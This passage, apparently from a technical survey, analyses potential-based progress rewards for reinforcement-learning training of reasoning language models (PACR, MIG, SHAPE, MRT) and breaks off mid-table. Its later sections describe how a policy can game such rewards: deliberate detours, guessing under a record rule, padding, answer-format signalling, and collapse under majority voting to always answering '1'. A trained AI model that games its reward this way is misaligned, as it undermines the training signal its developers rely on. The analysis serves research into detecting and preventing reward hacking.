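All attempts at a question share the same $\Phi_0$, so it cannot favour one over another. The other term depends on how the attempt ended, so the final potential has to be zero. If it weren't, and there were no discount, a correct attempt ending at a potential of 0.2 would collect 1.2 (leaving out $\Phi_0$), and a wrong one ending at 0.9 would collect 0.9. Doubling the weight of the extra rewards would change the totals to 1.4 and 1.8, so the wrong attempt would score higher. Giving every finished attempt the same positive potential would work without a discount, but with one it would favour short attempts.

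The result of the attempt still counts when the final potential is zero, because the outcome reward $R$ is added separately. Setting the final potential to $R$ and rewarding only the changes in potential is equivalent.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why a fixed potential is safe. A learner that receives extra rewards based on the potential makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward, so the potential only changes where learning starts. This explanation does not extend to a scorer that keeps changing, because a learner has only one set of initial estimates.

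### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that depend on the time as well as the state:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

The intermediate terms in the sum still cancel, because the learner gains the same potential on reaching a state as it loses on leaving. A state's potential may change between visits, but it must stay fixed during each visit.

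Updating the scorer halfway through an attempt would break this condition. Suppose the old version gives a prefix 0.60, and the new version gives the same prefix 0.75 when the next step begins. The reward for the step ending at that prefix adds 0.60, and the reward for the next step subtracts 0.75, so the total falls by 0.15 because of the update and not because of any reasoning step. Scoring all the prefixes of an attempt with the same version avoids this. The next batch can then use a new version without leaving uncancelled terms in the total.

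### With a final potential of zero, the scorer supplies only a baseline

Without a discount and with $\Phi_T = 0$, the return from step $k$ onward is

$$G_k = R + \sum_{j=k}^{T}\big(\Phi_j-\Phi_{j-1}\big) = R - \Phi_{k-1}$$

All that remains of the scorer is the potential of the prefix $p$ on which step $k$ builds. A policy-gradient update multiplies the return by the gradient of the step's log-probability. Averaged over the steps $h$ that the policy might write next, the potential contributes

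$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p)}\big[\Phi(p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(h\mid p)\big]=\Phi(p)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_h\pi_\theta(h\mid p)=\Phi(p)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The potential can be factored out of the average because it does not depend on $h$. Since the probabilities of all possible next steps always add up to 1, subtracting the potential leaves the average update unchanged. A quantity that can be subtracted without changing the average update is called a baseline.

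The derivation holds for any source of $\Phi$, whether a live scorer, a frozen one, a separate critic or a random number generator, provided the trainer detaches the score. It also holds when the score contains sampling noise, if that noise is independent of the next step, as it is when the potential is the share of correct forced answers. A scorer that changes between updates therefore does not change the average direction of training.

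The baseline does affect the variance. Suppose the policy succeeds from a given prefix 90% of the time. The average square of $R - b$, a rough measure of noise, is $0.9(1-b)^2 + 0.1b^2$. This is 0.09 for a well-calibrated baseline of 0.9, 0.25 for a baseline of 0.5, 0.90 for no baseline and 15.3 for a baseline that is a log-probability of −3. A poor scorer can therefore slow training considerably without changing its objective.

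In practice the cancellation is not quite exact. PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch can change a token's probability. Whether the limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, which the baseline can change.

This result casts doubt on an objection to MRT. The advantage that Ai and colleagues print for it can be rewritten as

$$A_k = (1+\alpha)R-\alpha\,\Phi_{k-1}$$

They argue that it invites "sandbagging", in which the policy passes through states of low potential to earn larger bonuses for recovering. But the potential before a segment depends on earlier segments, whose advantages do not include it, so a segment that lowers the potential gets no credit for the larger bonus that follows. On average, the update is the outcome update multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

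Ai and colleagues do have evidence that something went wrong. Late in their MRT run, the share of segments that lowered the potential spiked repeatedly, while under SHAPE it declined steadily. MRT doesn't penalise such drops, so it is unsurprising that it didn't prevent them, and the spikes don't show that the policy was optimising for them. The formula also doesn't explain why MRT shortened attempts in all three of their comparisons. Clipping, normalisation or a difference between the formula and the code may be responsible.

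### A two-step example

Suppose the policy starts with step $a$ or step $b$, equally often, and then writes a second step and an answer. The answer is correct 60% of the time after $a$ and 40% after $b$. To isolate the effect of the scorer, we keep the policy fixed while a separate scorer changes from version 1 to version 2.

| Prefix | Potential, version 1 | Potential, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
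| After $a$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After $b$ | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| After $a$ and the second step | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After $b$ and the second step | 0.60 | 0.95 |

With a final potential of zero, the average return from the first step under version 1 is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for $a$ and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for $b$. Under version 2 the returns are 0.1 and −0.1. The return for $a$ is 0.2 higher than for $b$ under both versions, which equals the difference in their success rates. The gap between second steps is also the same under both versions. After $a$, a second step that leads to a correct answer has a return of 0.5 under version 1 and 0.4 under version 2, while one that leads to a wrong answer has −0.5 and −0.6 respectively, a difference of 1 in each case.

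Either of two small changes to the rule would make the scorer affect training. The trainer can keep the final potential in the sum or give the first step credit only for its own gain.

| Advantage of the first step | Lead of $a$ over $b$, version 1 | Lead of $a$ over $b$, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $R - \Phi_0$ (final potential set to zero) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| $R + \Phi_2 - \Phi_0$ (final potential kept) | +0.30 | −0.15 |
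| $R + \Phi_1 - \Phi_0$ (own gain only) | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Under version 2, both altered rules push the policy towards the step that fails more often. If the progress term had a weight of 0.3 instead of 1, the last two entries under version 2 would be +0.10 and +0.11. $a$ would still come out ahead, but by less than its success rate warrants.

### Keeping the final potential

If the final potential stays in the sum with weight $\beta$, the policy is no longer maximising only its success rate. At update $n$, with scorer parameters $\phi_n$, it is maximising

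$$J_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R+\beta\,\Phi_{\phi_n}(\text{finished reasoning})\big]$$

The starting potential cancels when the trainer compares attempts at the same question, but the final potential remains. It acts as a bonus for attempts after which the scorer assigns a high probability to the reference answer, so attempts with the same outcome can receive different rewards.

A live scorer sets $\phi_n$ to the policy's current parameters, and a detached update then improves $J_n$ as if the scorer were fixed. The next update uses $J_{n+1}$, which may rank the same policies differently, so the run does not maximize any single function. At best it settles on a policy that training on its own scores would not change, and there may be several such policies.

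The live scorer's final confidence, the probability it gives the reference answer, should still be close to the model's actual chance of answering correctly, because the same model writes the answer immediately afterwards. A gap like the one in the example, 0.95 against a success rate of 40%, would be hard to explain unless the scorer were a different model or the phrase that forces the answer changed the result. If the potential is that probability itself, the bonus it adds mostly repeats the outcome reward with less noise.

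A logarithmic bonus changes this, because it favours reasoning that rarely leaves the correct answer improbable, even if that reasoning succeeds somewhat less often on average. Suppose one way of reasoning always leaves the correct answer at a probability of 0.5, and another leaves it at 0.99 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The second succeeds slightly more often, 52% against 50%, but its average log-probability is −1.50, compared with −0.69 for the first. A bonus with a weight of more than about 0.025 therefore makes the first the better choice.

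### PACR: scaling and positive advantages

Dense-PACR keeps the final potential and then applies min-max scaling. If $\gamma = 1$, the return of the first step is $\ell_T - \ell_0$. All eight attempts start from the same question, so they share $\ell_0$ and the scaling removes it. The step term for the first step then depends only on the policy's confidence at the end of each attempt, regardless of how much that step contributed.

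At later steps, the attempts have different prefixes. Subtracting $\ell_{k-1}$ alone would still be harmless, but the trainer then divides by the range of returns in the group. That range depends partly on the step being scored, so the baseline cancels only approximately.

Scaling also makes the advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the eight returns, so they stay the same if a new version of the scorer doubles every log-probability gain. But scaling magnifies small differences that may mean nothing. Returns that run from 1.00 to 1.01 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, just like returns that run from 0 to 5.

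Averaged over many samples, the scaled term can make weak steps less likely. Yoon and colleagues describe it as a purely positive signal that does not penalise weak steps, which is true only for a single sample. If every possible next step has an advantage of 0.05, the average update is zero, by the same calculation as for a baseline. If one step has an advantage of 0.02 and the alternatives average 0.05, training makes that step less likely over many samples, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

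The experiment Yoon and colleagues use to support positive advantages also changes two things at once, because the alternative allows negative advantages and does not divide by the range. At the same weight of 0.1, a return 4.83 above the mean of the other attempts would contribute 0.48 to the advantage, almost five times the maximum under min-max scaling. The alternative could therefore plateau lower because of the size of its advantages, not their sign.

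Sparse-PACR departs from the theorem more clearly, because it counts positive gains regardless of size. An attempt with nine gains of 0.1 and one loss of 5 scores 0.9, even though the reference answer has become far less probable overall. When correctness has a weight of 0.9 and this score a weight of 0.1, a correct attempt always earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.1. The scorer can therefore affect the ranking among correct attempts and among wrong ones, but it cannot put a wrong attempt above a correct one.

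### MIG: rewarding the best score so far

The intermediate terms in MIG's gains cancel when summed, as long as the state includes the highest score reached so far as well as the text. That highest score serves as the potential, but it is not zero at the end of an attempt, so the policy is trained to maximise the outcome reward plus a bonus for peak confidence. Wang and colleagues state that their identity is algebraic and does not make the full objective policy-invariant.

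The highest score also tends to rise with the number of scores taken. Suppose confidence has levelled off, but differences in wording make scores vary around the plateau with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five scores is on average 0.58 above the plateau, and the highest of twenty is 0.93 above it. The longer attempt gets an extra 0.35 on average without getting closer to the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer attempts have more chances to reach a new high through noise. The outcome reward and limits on length reduce this effect but do not remove it.

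The size of the reward also depends on how well the policy can answer before it reasons. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the total MIG reward cannot exceed $-\ell_0$. If training raises the starting score $\ell_0$ on a question from −2.3 to −0.1, the largest possible reward falls from 2.3 to 0.1. Without normalisation, the progress reward would shrink as the policy learned to answer the question. But MIG normalises the reward within each group, which scales even the small remaining differences back up to the standard size.

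### Group normalisation

GRPO-style normalisation changes the objective even when there is no progress reward. Subtracting the group mean is harmless. The mean includes the attempt itself, but in a group of eight this only multiplies the advantage by 7/8 compared with subtracting the mean of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation is different. In a large group with success rate $p$, the standard deviation of the outcomes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

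$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The policy then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions, where $p$ is the success rate on a question, instead of the average of $p$ itself. A small increase in $p$ raises this objective about 7.1 times as much as it would raise the average success rate when $p$ is 2%, and twice as much when $p$ is 50%.

With outcome rewards, these weights depend only on how often the policy succeeds. When the trainer normalises progress rewards, they also depend on the scorer. After normalisation, a question on which the eight totals differ by hundredths counts as much as one on which they differ by several units. Wang and colleagues note that normalisation cancels a change that raises every score in the group equally, but not an error that affects some attempts more than others.

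### SHAPE: one-step credit and the cost of length

The theorem applies to rewards that the learner sums through the end of the episode. SHAPE instead uses each extra reward directly in the advantage of its own segment, which is $R + \alpha(\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1})$ when $\gamma_k = 1$. The potential before the segment is a baseline, but the potential after it depends on what the policy just wrote, and no later term cancels it. The policy therefore gets a bonus for segments that make an immediate answer more likely to be correct.

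How much this matters depends on what $\Phi$ measures. If $\Phi_k$ were the policy's true chance of eventual success after the segment, the average of $R$ from that point would also be $\Phi_k$. The average advantage would then be $(1+\alpha)\Phi_k$ minus a baseline, so the progress term would strengthen the correct signal without changing its direction. Any difference between forced-answer accuracy and the true chance of success, such as the one partway through a long derivation, directly affects the update.

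SHAPE's length-dependent discount gives the scorer a further influence, which becomes visible when the extra reward is split in two:

$$\gamma_k\Phi_k-\Phi_{k-1}=(\Phi_k-\Phi_{k-1})-(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi_k$$

The last term penalizes length, and the penalty grows with the potential. As a live scorer becomes more confident during training, the penalty for the same text increases. Some of the pressure towards shorter reasoning therefore comes from the change in the scorer.

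Ai and colleagues give up policy invariance to get shorter reasoning. They prove instead that every correct attempt earns a higher total reward than every wrong one if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, because a correct attempt earns at least $1-\alpha$ and a wrong one at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds for any scorer whose potentials lie between 0 and 1.

Scoring every correct attempt above every wrong one does not guarantee that training favours the step that succeeds more often, because the policy chooses steps without knowing how the attempt will end. In the two-step example, $a$ succeeds 20 percentage points more often than $b$. With SHAPE's $\alpha$ of 0.3 and no length penalty, $b$ gets the larger average advantage once its potential exceeds that of $a$ by more than 0.67. Training then favours $b$, even though it produces fewer correct attempts.

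### Using the agent's own value estimate as the potential

Bootstrapped reward shaping, a method from conventional reinforcement learning by Adamczyk and colleagues, closely resembles the live scorer. Its potential is the agent's current value estimate, or prediction of future reward, so the potential changes whenever the agent learns.

A short calculation shows how such a loop can settle. Let $V^*$ be the best achievable future reward from a state before shaping. A fixed potential that ends at zero lowers it to $V^*-\Phi$. Now let the potential be $\eta$ times the agent's estimate $V$ of this lowered value. The estimate agrees with itself when

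$$V=V^*-\eta V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{V^*}{1+\eta}$$

Suppose $V^*=0.8$ and $\eta=0.5$, and the estimate starts at 0 and is fully recomputed each time the potential changes. It moves through 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55 and converges to 0.533. With $\eta=1$, it alternates between 0.8 and 0 forever. Moving only halfway to each new value would instead bring it to 0.4 in one step. At every stage, the potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best even if the estimates oscillate.

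This argument relies on two features of a value estimate that a language model's confidence in the reference answer lacks. First, a value estimate is updated using the rewards the agent receives, which corrects it when it is too high. The policy's confidence need not accurately forecast its success after further reasoning. Second, a value estimate is zero once the episode is over, because no reward remains, whereas the policy's confidence is close to its maximum at the end of a good attempt. A trainer can set the final potential to zero, but PACR, MIG and SHAPE do not.

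### Stale scores within one batch

The scores can also become outdated within a batch. Generating attempts is slow, so trainers often generate one large batch and use it for several updates. If they compute the scores only once, at the start, every update after the first uses scores from an older version of the policy. This is harmless if the scores serve only as a baseline, apart from the effect of clipping. If the scores affect the direction of the update, the later updates optimize an outdated objective.

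*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate teachers on text that the student writes. The reward for a token is based on the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so it depends on the model in training. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.2, the difference is 0.92. If the first updates raise the student's probability to 0.5, the correct difference becomes zero, but the stored 0.92 still pushes the probability upward.

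Their student had 3 billion parameters and three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The KL divergence between the policy that wrote the batch and the current one grew from 0 with a single update per batch to 0.059 with four and 0.216 with 32. Gao and colleagues then recomputed the student's part of the reward before each update and reused the teacher's part. With four updates per batch, the results were:

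| Scores | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at the start of the batch | 23.05 | 21.07 | 47.16 | 30.43 |
| Recomputed before each update | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

Almost all of the 0.81-point gain comes from instruction following, because the loss in mathematics nearly cancels the gain in code. The instruction-following tests used one response per prompt, while the mathematics tests used 64 and the code tests used 10, and the comparison involves a single student model. This is modest evidence that stale scores do harm, and the reward measures distance from a teacher rather than progress towards an answer.

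Recomputing the scores took no measurable extra time, since the update already calculates the student's token probabilities. Progress rewards would need extra computation because the update does not calculate the probability of the reference answer after each prefix. PACR or MIG would need another scoring pass each time, and SHAPE would have to sample new forced answers. Refreshing scores within a batch also makes the reward change more often. By contrast, a frozen scorer keeps the reward fixed, but its scores become more out of date with every policy update.

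## How a policy can raise its own score without reasoning better

A progress reward can rise without better reasoning, either because the policy has learned to write text that scores higher or because the updates have changed the scorer. These two causes can be distinguished from the reward's gradient but not from its value.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let $z$ be the reasoning in an attempt at question $q$ and $S_\theta(z)$ the score that a live scorer gives it. The average score is

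$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid q)\,S_\theta(z)$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule produces two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[S_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid q)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta S_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first changes which reasoning the policy writes. The second changes the scores of the reasoning it already writes.

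Suppose the policy writes reasoning A or B equally often, and the score is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer, which is 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The average score is 0.5. If the policy learns to write A 70% of the time, the average rises to 0.62. An update could also raise the average to 0.62 without changing the policy's reasoning, by increasing the answer's probability after B from 0.2 to 0.44.

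When the score is the log-probability of the reference answer, the second term is the hidden supervised training that detaching is meant to prevent. With progress gains the effect is odder. The gains of an attempt add up to $\ell_T-\ell_0$, the final log-probability minus the one before any reasoning, so the second term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_T\big]-\nabla_\theta \ell_0$$

The minus sign on $\ell_0$ pushes down the policy's chance of answering from the question alone, but only if the implementation doesn't detach the score from the gradient. Lowering $\ell_0$ from −1 to −3 would add 2 to the total without improving any reasoning step.

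### When the second term is wanted

Raising the score through the scorer is sometimes legitimate. If the score is the probability of the reference answer after the finished reasoning, its average is the policy's chance of giving exactly that answer. The two terms then add up to the average update of ordinary outcome training. The first term trains the reasoning and the second trains the answer that follows it, so without the second the policy wouldn't be taught to answer.

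With the logarithm the objective is a little different, because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_\theta(y^*\mid q,z)\big]\le\log\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_\theta(y^*\mid q,z)\big]$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer. Training on the left side raises a lower bound on the log of the success rate, and it still needs both terms. After poor reasoning, the supervised term is also much larger than it would be if we trained on the probability itself. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so where the reasoning leaves the reference answer at 1%, the supervised term is a hundred times larger in the logarithmic version. The logarithmic version therefore trains the policy to state the right answer even after reasoning that points to a different one, which weakens the link between reasoning and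 answer that any progress score depends on.

Wang and colleagues describe JEPO (Tang and colleagues, 2025) and VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) as methods that optimise the policy's probability of a reference answer, and LaTRO (Chen and colleagues, 2024) as one that uses the same model to generate and assess reasoning. A method that actually optimises that probability has to keep the second term. MIG can leave the term out because it uses the probability only to rank attempts.

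### What detaching leaves in place

Detaching the score removes the second term from the gradient, but the scorer still changes. The outcome reward makes every token of a correct attempt more likely, including the reference answer at the end, so the same reasoning will usually score higher in the next round. MIG's imitation term has this effect too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix can get a different score at a later checkpoint, and that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the reference answer more likely.

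A detached update still differs from an attached one because it follows only the current scores, so the optimiser does not search for changes that will inflate later ones. Any inflation is a side effect, but it can reinforce itself. Suppose that, by chance, most correct attempts in one batch open with a certain phrase. The outcome update strengthens the association between that phrase and the correct answers, the scorer then assigns the phrase a positive gain, and the next progress reward makes it more common. MIG's experiments don't test for such a loop, so it remains hypothetical for progress rewards.

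The loop is well documented for another kind of reward, majority voting, in which the trainer rewards each attempt that agrees with the most common answer in its group. A vote count has no gradient, so the second term is zero from the start, but training still collapses.

### Confidence in which answer?

Majority voting is an example of self-anchored confidence, in which the policy's own output determines which answer counts as correct. PACR and MIG are reference-anchored because the reference answer comes with the question.

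Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time and other answers 10% of the time. Under majority voting, the wrong answer usually wins, so the policy can get the maximum reward by giving it every time, which lowers its accuracy from 30% to zero. Under a reference-anchored score, the policy loses reward when it shifts probability from the correct answer to the wrong one. If the correct answer's probability drops from 30% to 10%, its log-probability falls from −1.20 to −2.30.

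A model's confidence in its own answer is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by the average probability of its final-answer tokens. On RewardMATH, a test in which a scorer must pick the one correct solution out of ten, this method picked correctly 27.1% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 13.3% when the same model was asked to grade the solutions and 10% by chance.

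Du and colleagues then used reference answers to sort the model's solutions into correct and incorrect ones. They selected the pairs with the largest difference in confidence and trained the model to prefer the correct solution in each. After two rounds, selecting a solution by its score gave a correct one 38.7% of the time. Unlike majority voting, this method checks confident solutions against reference answers before reinforcing them.

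### Collapse when the reward is agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough early test in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting over 32 attempts per question, and compared this with the same training on correct answers. They measured average accuracy on three competition sets that the policy had not trained on.

At first, voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy, and on two of the three training sets it matched training on correct answers to within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at around three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed as the voting reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. After 1,200 steps, the policy responded to every prompt with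 incoherent text and the final answer 1. This policy is optimal for the reward because attempts that always end in the same answer always agree.

Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, although it remained stable on MATH. Restricting training to the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data. Agreement on these questions soon reached about 90%, which left little reward to gain from further agreement.

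In one remedy, Shafayat and colleagues broke the loop by having the starting model vote once on every question, then training on the winning answers. The run stayed stable and performed about as well as live voting at its best. Some of the winning answers were wrong, but they stayed fixed as the policy changed, so answering 1 to everything would have received almost no reward.

This can happen without the policy losing its ability to reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two attempts by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the policy correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both attempts then give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward. A reference-anchored score would have penalised this, because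 a policy about to write 0 assigns little probability to 68.4.

Voting can also fail in a less obvious way. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the AIME 2024 problems and found that agreement rose much faster under voting than under training with correct answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

### Why agreement amplifies what is already there

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and suppose that a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ restrains each round of training. The best policy for that round gives the majority answer a probability of

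$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$ and a starting value of 0.4, successive rounds give 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. The formula doesn't include correctness, so the answer that is most common at the start becomes more common each round, whether or not it is correct, and the policy converges to giving it every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar proposition.

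The calculation assumes that the majority never changes and that the KL penalty in each round is relative to the latest policy. If the penalty were relative to a fixed starting policy, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64. A real update also goes only part of the way to the optimum, and a probability can rise every round without reaching 1. So the theorem describes a tendency rather than the speed of an actual run. With the penalty weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, even a single full step would raise the probability of the majority answer almost to 1.

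He et al. tested this tendency by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding the model for assigning high probability to its own text. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the policy's most likely answer was right and only increased its confidence. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Amplification can still help on other problems. When trained on each of six problems where the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, the policy learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. However, these two had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were favourable cases.

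Their larger experiment compared five rewards on about 17,000 DAPO problems, with separate tuning for each.

| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement on the final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | How far each next-token distribution is from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens | Very short answers |
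| Token-level entropy | Average spread of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

A score that multiplies token probabilities favours brevity, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while fifty have a product of 0.005. A score that averages them favours padding, because a phrase the policy has already repeated several times is easy to predict, so each further repetition raises the average. PACR and MIG avoid both problems in this form because they score the tokens of the reference answer, which the policy cannot shorten or pad.

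Tuning postponed the decline but didn't prevent it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. All of these runs used one small model, but Shafayat et al. found similar results with much larger models, which makes the pattern more credible.

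According to *No Free Lunch*, rewards based on certainty initially match or beat outcome rewards for base models but do little to improve models that are already instruction-tuned.

Later methods try to catch the problem early. TTRL-Guard, for example, checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

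These results don't fully apply to progress rewards such as PACR and MIG, which use a reference answer. The policy that answered 1 to every question would score poorly under either one whenever the reference answer was different. MIG also improved accuracy on text benchmarks when Wang and colleagues left out the outcome reward. A reference answer prevents the kind of collapse seen with voting, but a policy can still raise its score in several smaller ways without reasoning better.

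### Losing confidence and regaining it

Wang and colleagues designed MIG's record rule to prevent what they call "pump-and-dump", in which the policy first writes something that lowers the reference answer's probability, then is rewarded for raising it again. This works only if the reward rule ignores losses or gives them less weight than gains. In a sum of plain differences, the penalty for the drop cancels the reward for the recovery. With scores of −3, −1, −2 and −1, the differences sum to 2, but counting only the positive ones gives 3.

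Wang and colleagues prove that under MIG, inserting any detour below the previous record leaves the total unchanged. They did not train a policy on unfiltered gains to see whether it would learn to make detours, but they compared several totals on 84 finished attempts at grade-school problems. MIG's total had a rank correlation of 0.671 with their estimate of success, compared with 0.411 for clipped differences, which presumably set losses to zero. This is consistent with the worry about recoveries. However, the plain difference between the last score and the first reached 0.670, so on this measure the record rule did almost no better than simple subtraction.

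The record rule can also be exploited because it ignores losses. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and writes down a guess instead of working on the problem. With probability 0.3 the guess is right, and the reference answer's probability rises to 0.95. Otherwise it falls to 0.02. The average probability stays at about 0.3, as it should when a step adds no reasoning. The guess loses 1.55 on average under plain log-probability gains, but it gains 0.35 under MIG because a wrong guess is not penalized, and the policy could then list a second and a third candidate. An attempt that later solves the problem properly would gain little from guessing, because it would set the same record anyway. In a group where every attempt fails, however, guesses could determine which attempts the progress term reinforces. Nobody has reported a policy doing this, and the small weight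 of the MIG term (0.01) may be enough to discourage it.

### Deliberate detours: SHAPE's test of MRT

Ai and colleagues claim that MRT teaches the policy to deliberately enter states from which it cannot answer, to collect larger bonuses for recovering. The formula they print doesn't create this incentive on average, as the previous section showed.

The evidence is the late spikes in how often the potential dropped during MRT runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A count of drops doesn't show whether a drop came from a deliberate detour, an ordinary mistake or noise in the forced answers.

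Another measurement by Ai and colleagues weakens the claim that the policy takes strategic detours under MRT. They grouped gains in potential by how often the policy answered correctly from the starting point. Starting points with a success rate of at most a quarter accounted for 44.4% of the gains under SHAPE and 40.6% under MRT. They interpret SHAPE's higher share as a sign that it teaches the policy to rescue difficult attempts. But recoveries from deliberate detours would also fall into this group, and by that measure SHAPE has more of them. A more direct test would count the drops in potential that the same attempt later recovers, and compare that count with one from a run trained on outcomes alone. So far, the evidence shows that SHAPE's curve was steadier in the two runs compared, but strategic detours under MRT are still a hypothesis.

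### Memorised answers and answer formats

If the policy has memorised the answer to a training question, the reference answer is already probable before the first step and stays probable whatever the policy writes, so its reasoning has almost no effect on the score. The raw gains shrink towards zero, but group normalisation scales up the remaining differences, so the progress term would still reward chance differences in wording. The experiments on PACR, MIG and SHAPE don't measure how often this happens with text questions.

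The closest evidence comes from questions about images, where a policy can sometimes guess the answer from the wording alone. Average accuracy on image tasks was 59.0% with MIG's visual gate, which is meant to discourage such guessing, and 56.1% without it. Most of the difference came from MathVerse, a set of mathematical diagrams, where accuracy was 39.4% with the gate and 33.6% without it. Accuracy on charts was slightly higher without the gate.

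Wang and colleagues also edited a bar chart so that the correct age group changed from 25–34 to 35–44. The model trained without the gate kept its old answer, the same one it gave for a blank image, while the fully trained model changed its answer. Wang and colleagues chose this example by hand, and the accuracy figures come from single runs. Still, it shows that a policy can give a correct answer without relying on the evidence, and that neither the outcome reward nor an ungated progress score necessarily prevents this.

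An easier way for a policy to raise its score is to signal the format of its answer. Suppose the policy has already found the right number and is equally likely to write it as 8/5 or 1.6, and the reference answer is 8/5. A step that announces a fraction might raise the probability of 8/5 from 0.5 to 0.95. That is a gain of 0.64 in log probability, nearly as much as a step that doubles the probability through real mathematical work, even though the policy knows nothing new. Scoring several equivalent forms of the answer reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues got a small improvement from this on MATH, which suggests that format mismatch matters somewhat but doesn't show that policies exploit it.

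Forced answers avoid this problem, but SHAPE's limit of 16 tokens per answer creates another. A policy that learns to answer more tersely could raise its potential at every boundary with the same reasoning. Its scores would rise because the scorer changed rather than the text, even though a count has no gradient.

### Holding back an answer

Some rules reward the policy for not being able to answer too soon. SHAPE's length penalty grows with the potential, so text written after the policy can already answer is penalized more. For two long segments with $\gamma_k=0.9$, the shaping terms add up to −0.10 if the potential stays at 0.5 throughout. The total is higher, at −0.06, if the potential falls to 0.1 and then returns to 0.5.

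However, SHAPE doesn't train on the total. Each segment receives only its own term. In the detour, the segment that lowers the potential gets −0.41 and the next gets +0.35, and none of the second segment's reward goes back to the first. Crediting segments separately makes SHAPE's objective depend on the scorer, but it also protects against this particular exploit. Ai and colleagues did not test whether the policy holds back confidence.

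Progressive confidence shaping, the method of Gai and colleagues, has no such protection. Its trainer adds the same bonus to every token in an attempt, and the bonus is larger when correct forced answers come late. Suppose the policy needs only one short calculation. If it calculates straight away, the shares of correct forced answers at the six checkpoints are [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], and the bonus is 0.5 before multiplication by $\eta$. If it first spends half the attempt restating the question, the shares are [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1] and the bonus is 0.9. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the update also reinforces the restatement because those tokens receive the bonus too.

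The results of Gai and colleagues are some evidence against pure stalling. On the hard version of Countdown, accuracy rose and logical flaws became much rarer, which padding alone is unlikely to achieve. But a count of flaws is a poor measure of how much of the text is padding. A better test would be to delete the opening of each attempt and check whether the policy still reaches the answer, since it should do so only if the opening was padding.

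## What training does to the policy's calibration

Several papers report that outcome training makes language models overconfident, though their measurements are mixed. Overconfidence could distort the progress gains that a live scorer assigns, but most of these papers' measurements are of the policy's confidence in its own answer, and PACR, MIG and SHAPE use a different quantity.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

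For a half-finished attempt, there are three events whose frequency a calibrated probability could match.

| Probability | Event it should match | Rewards that rely on the match |
|---|---|---|
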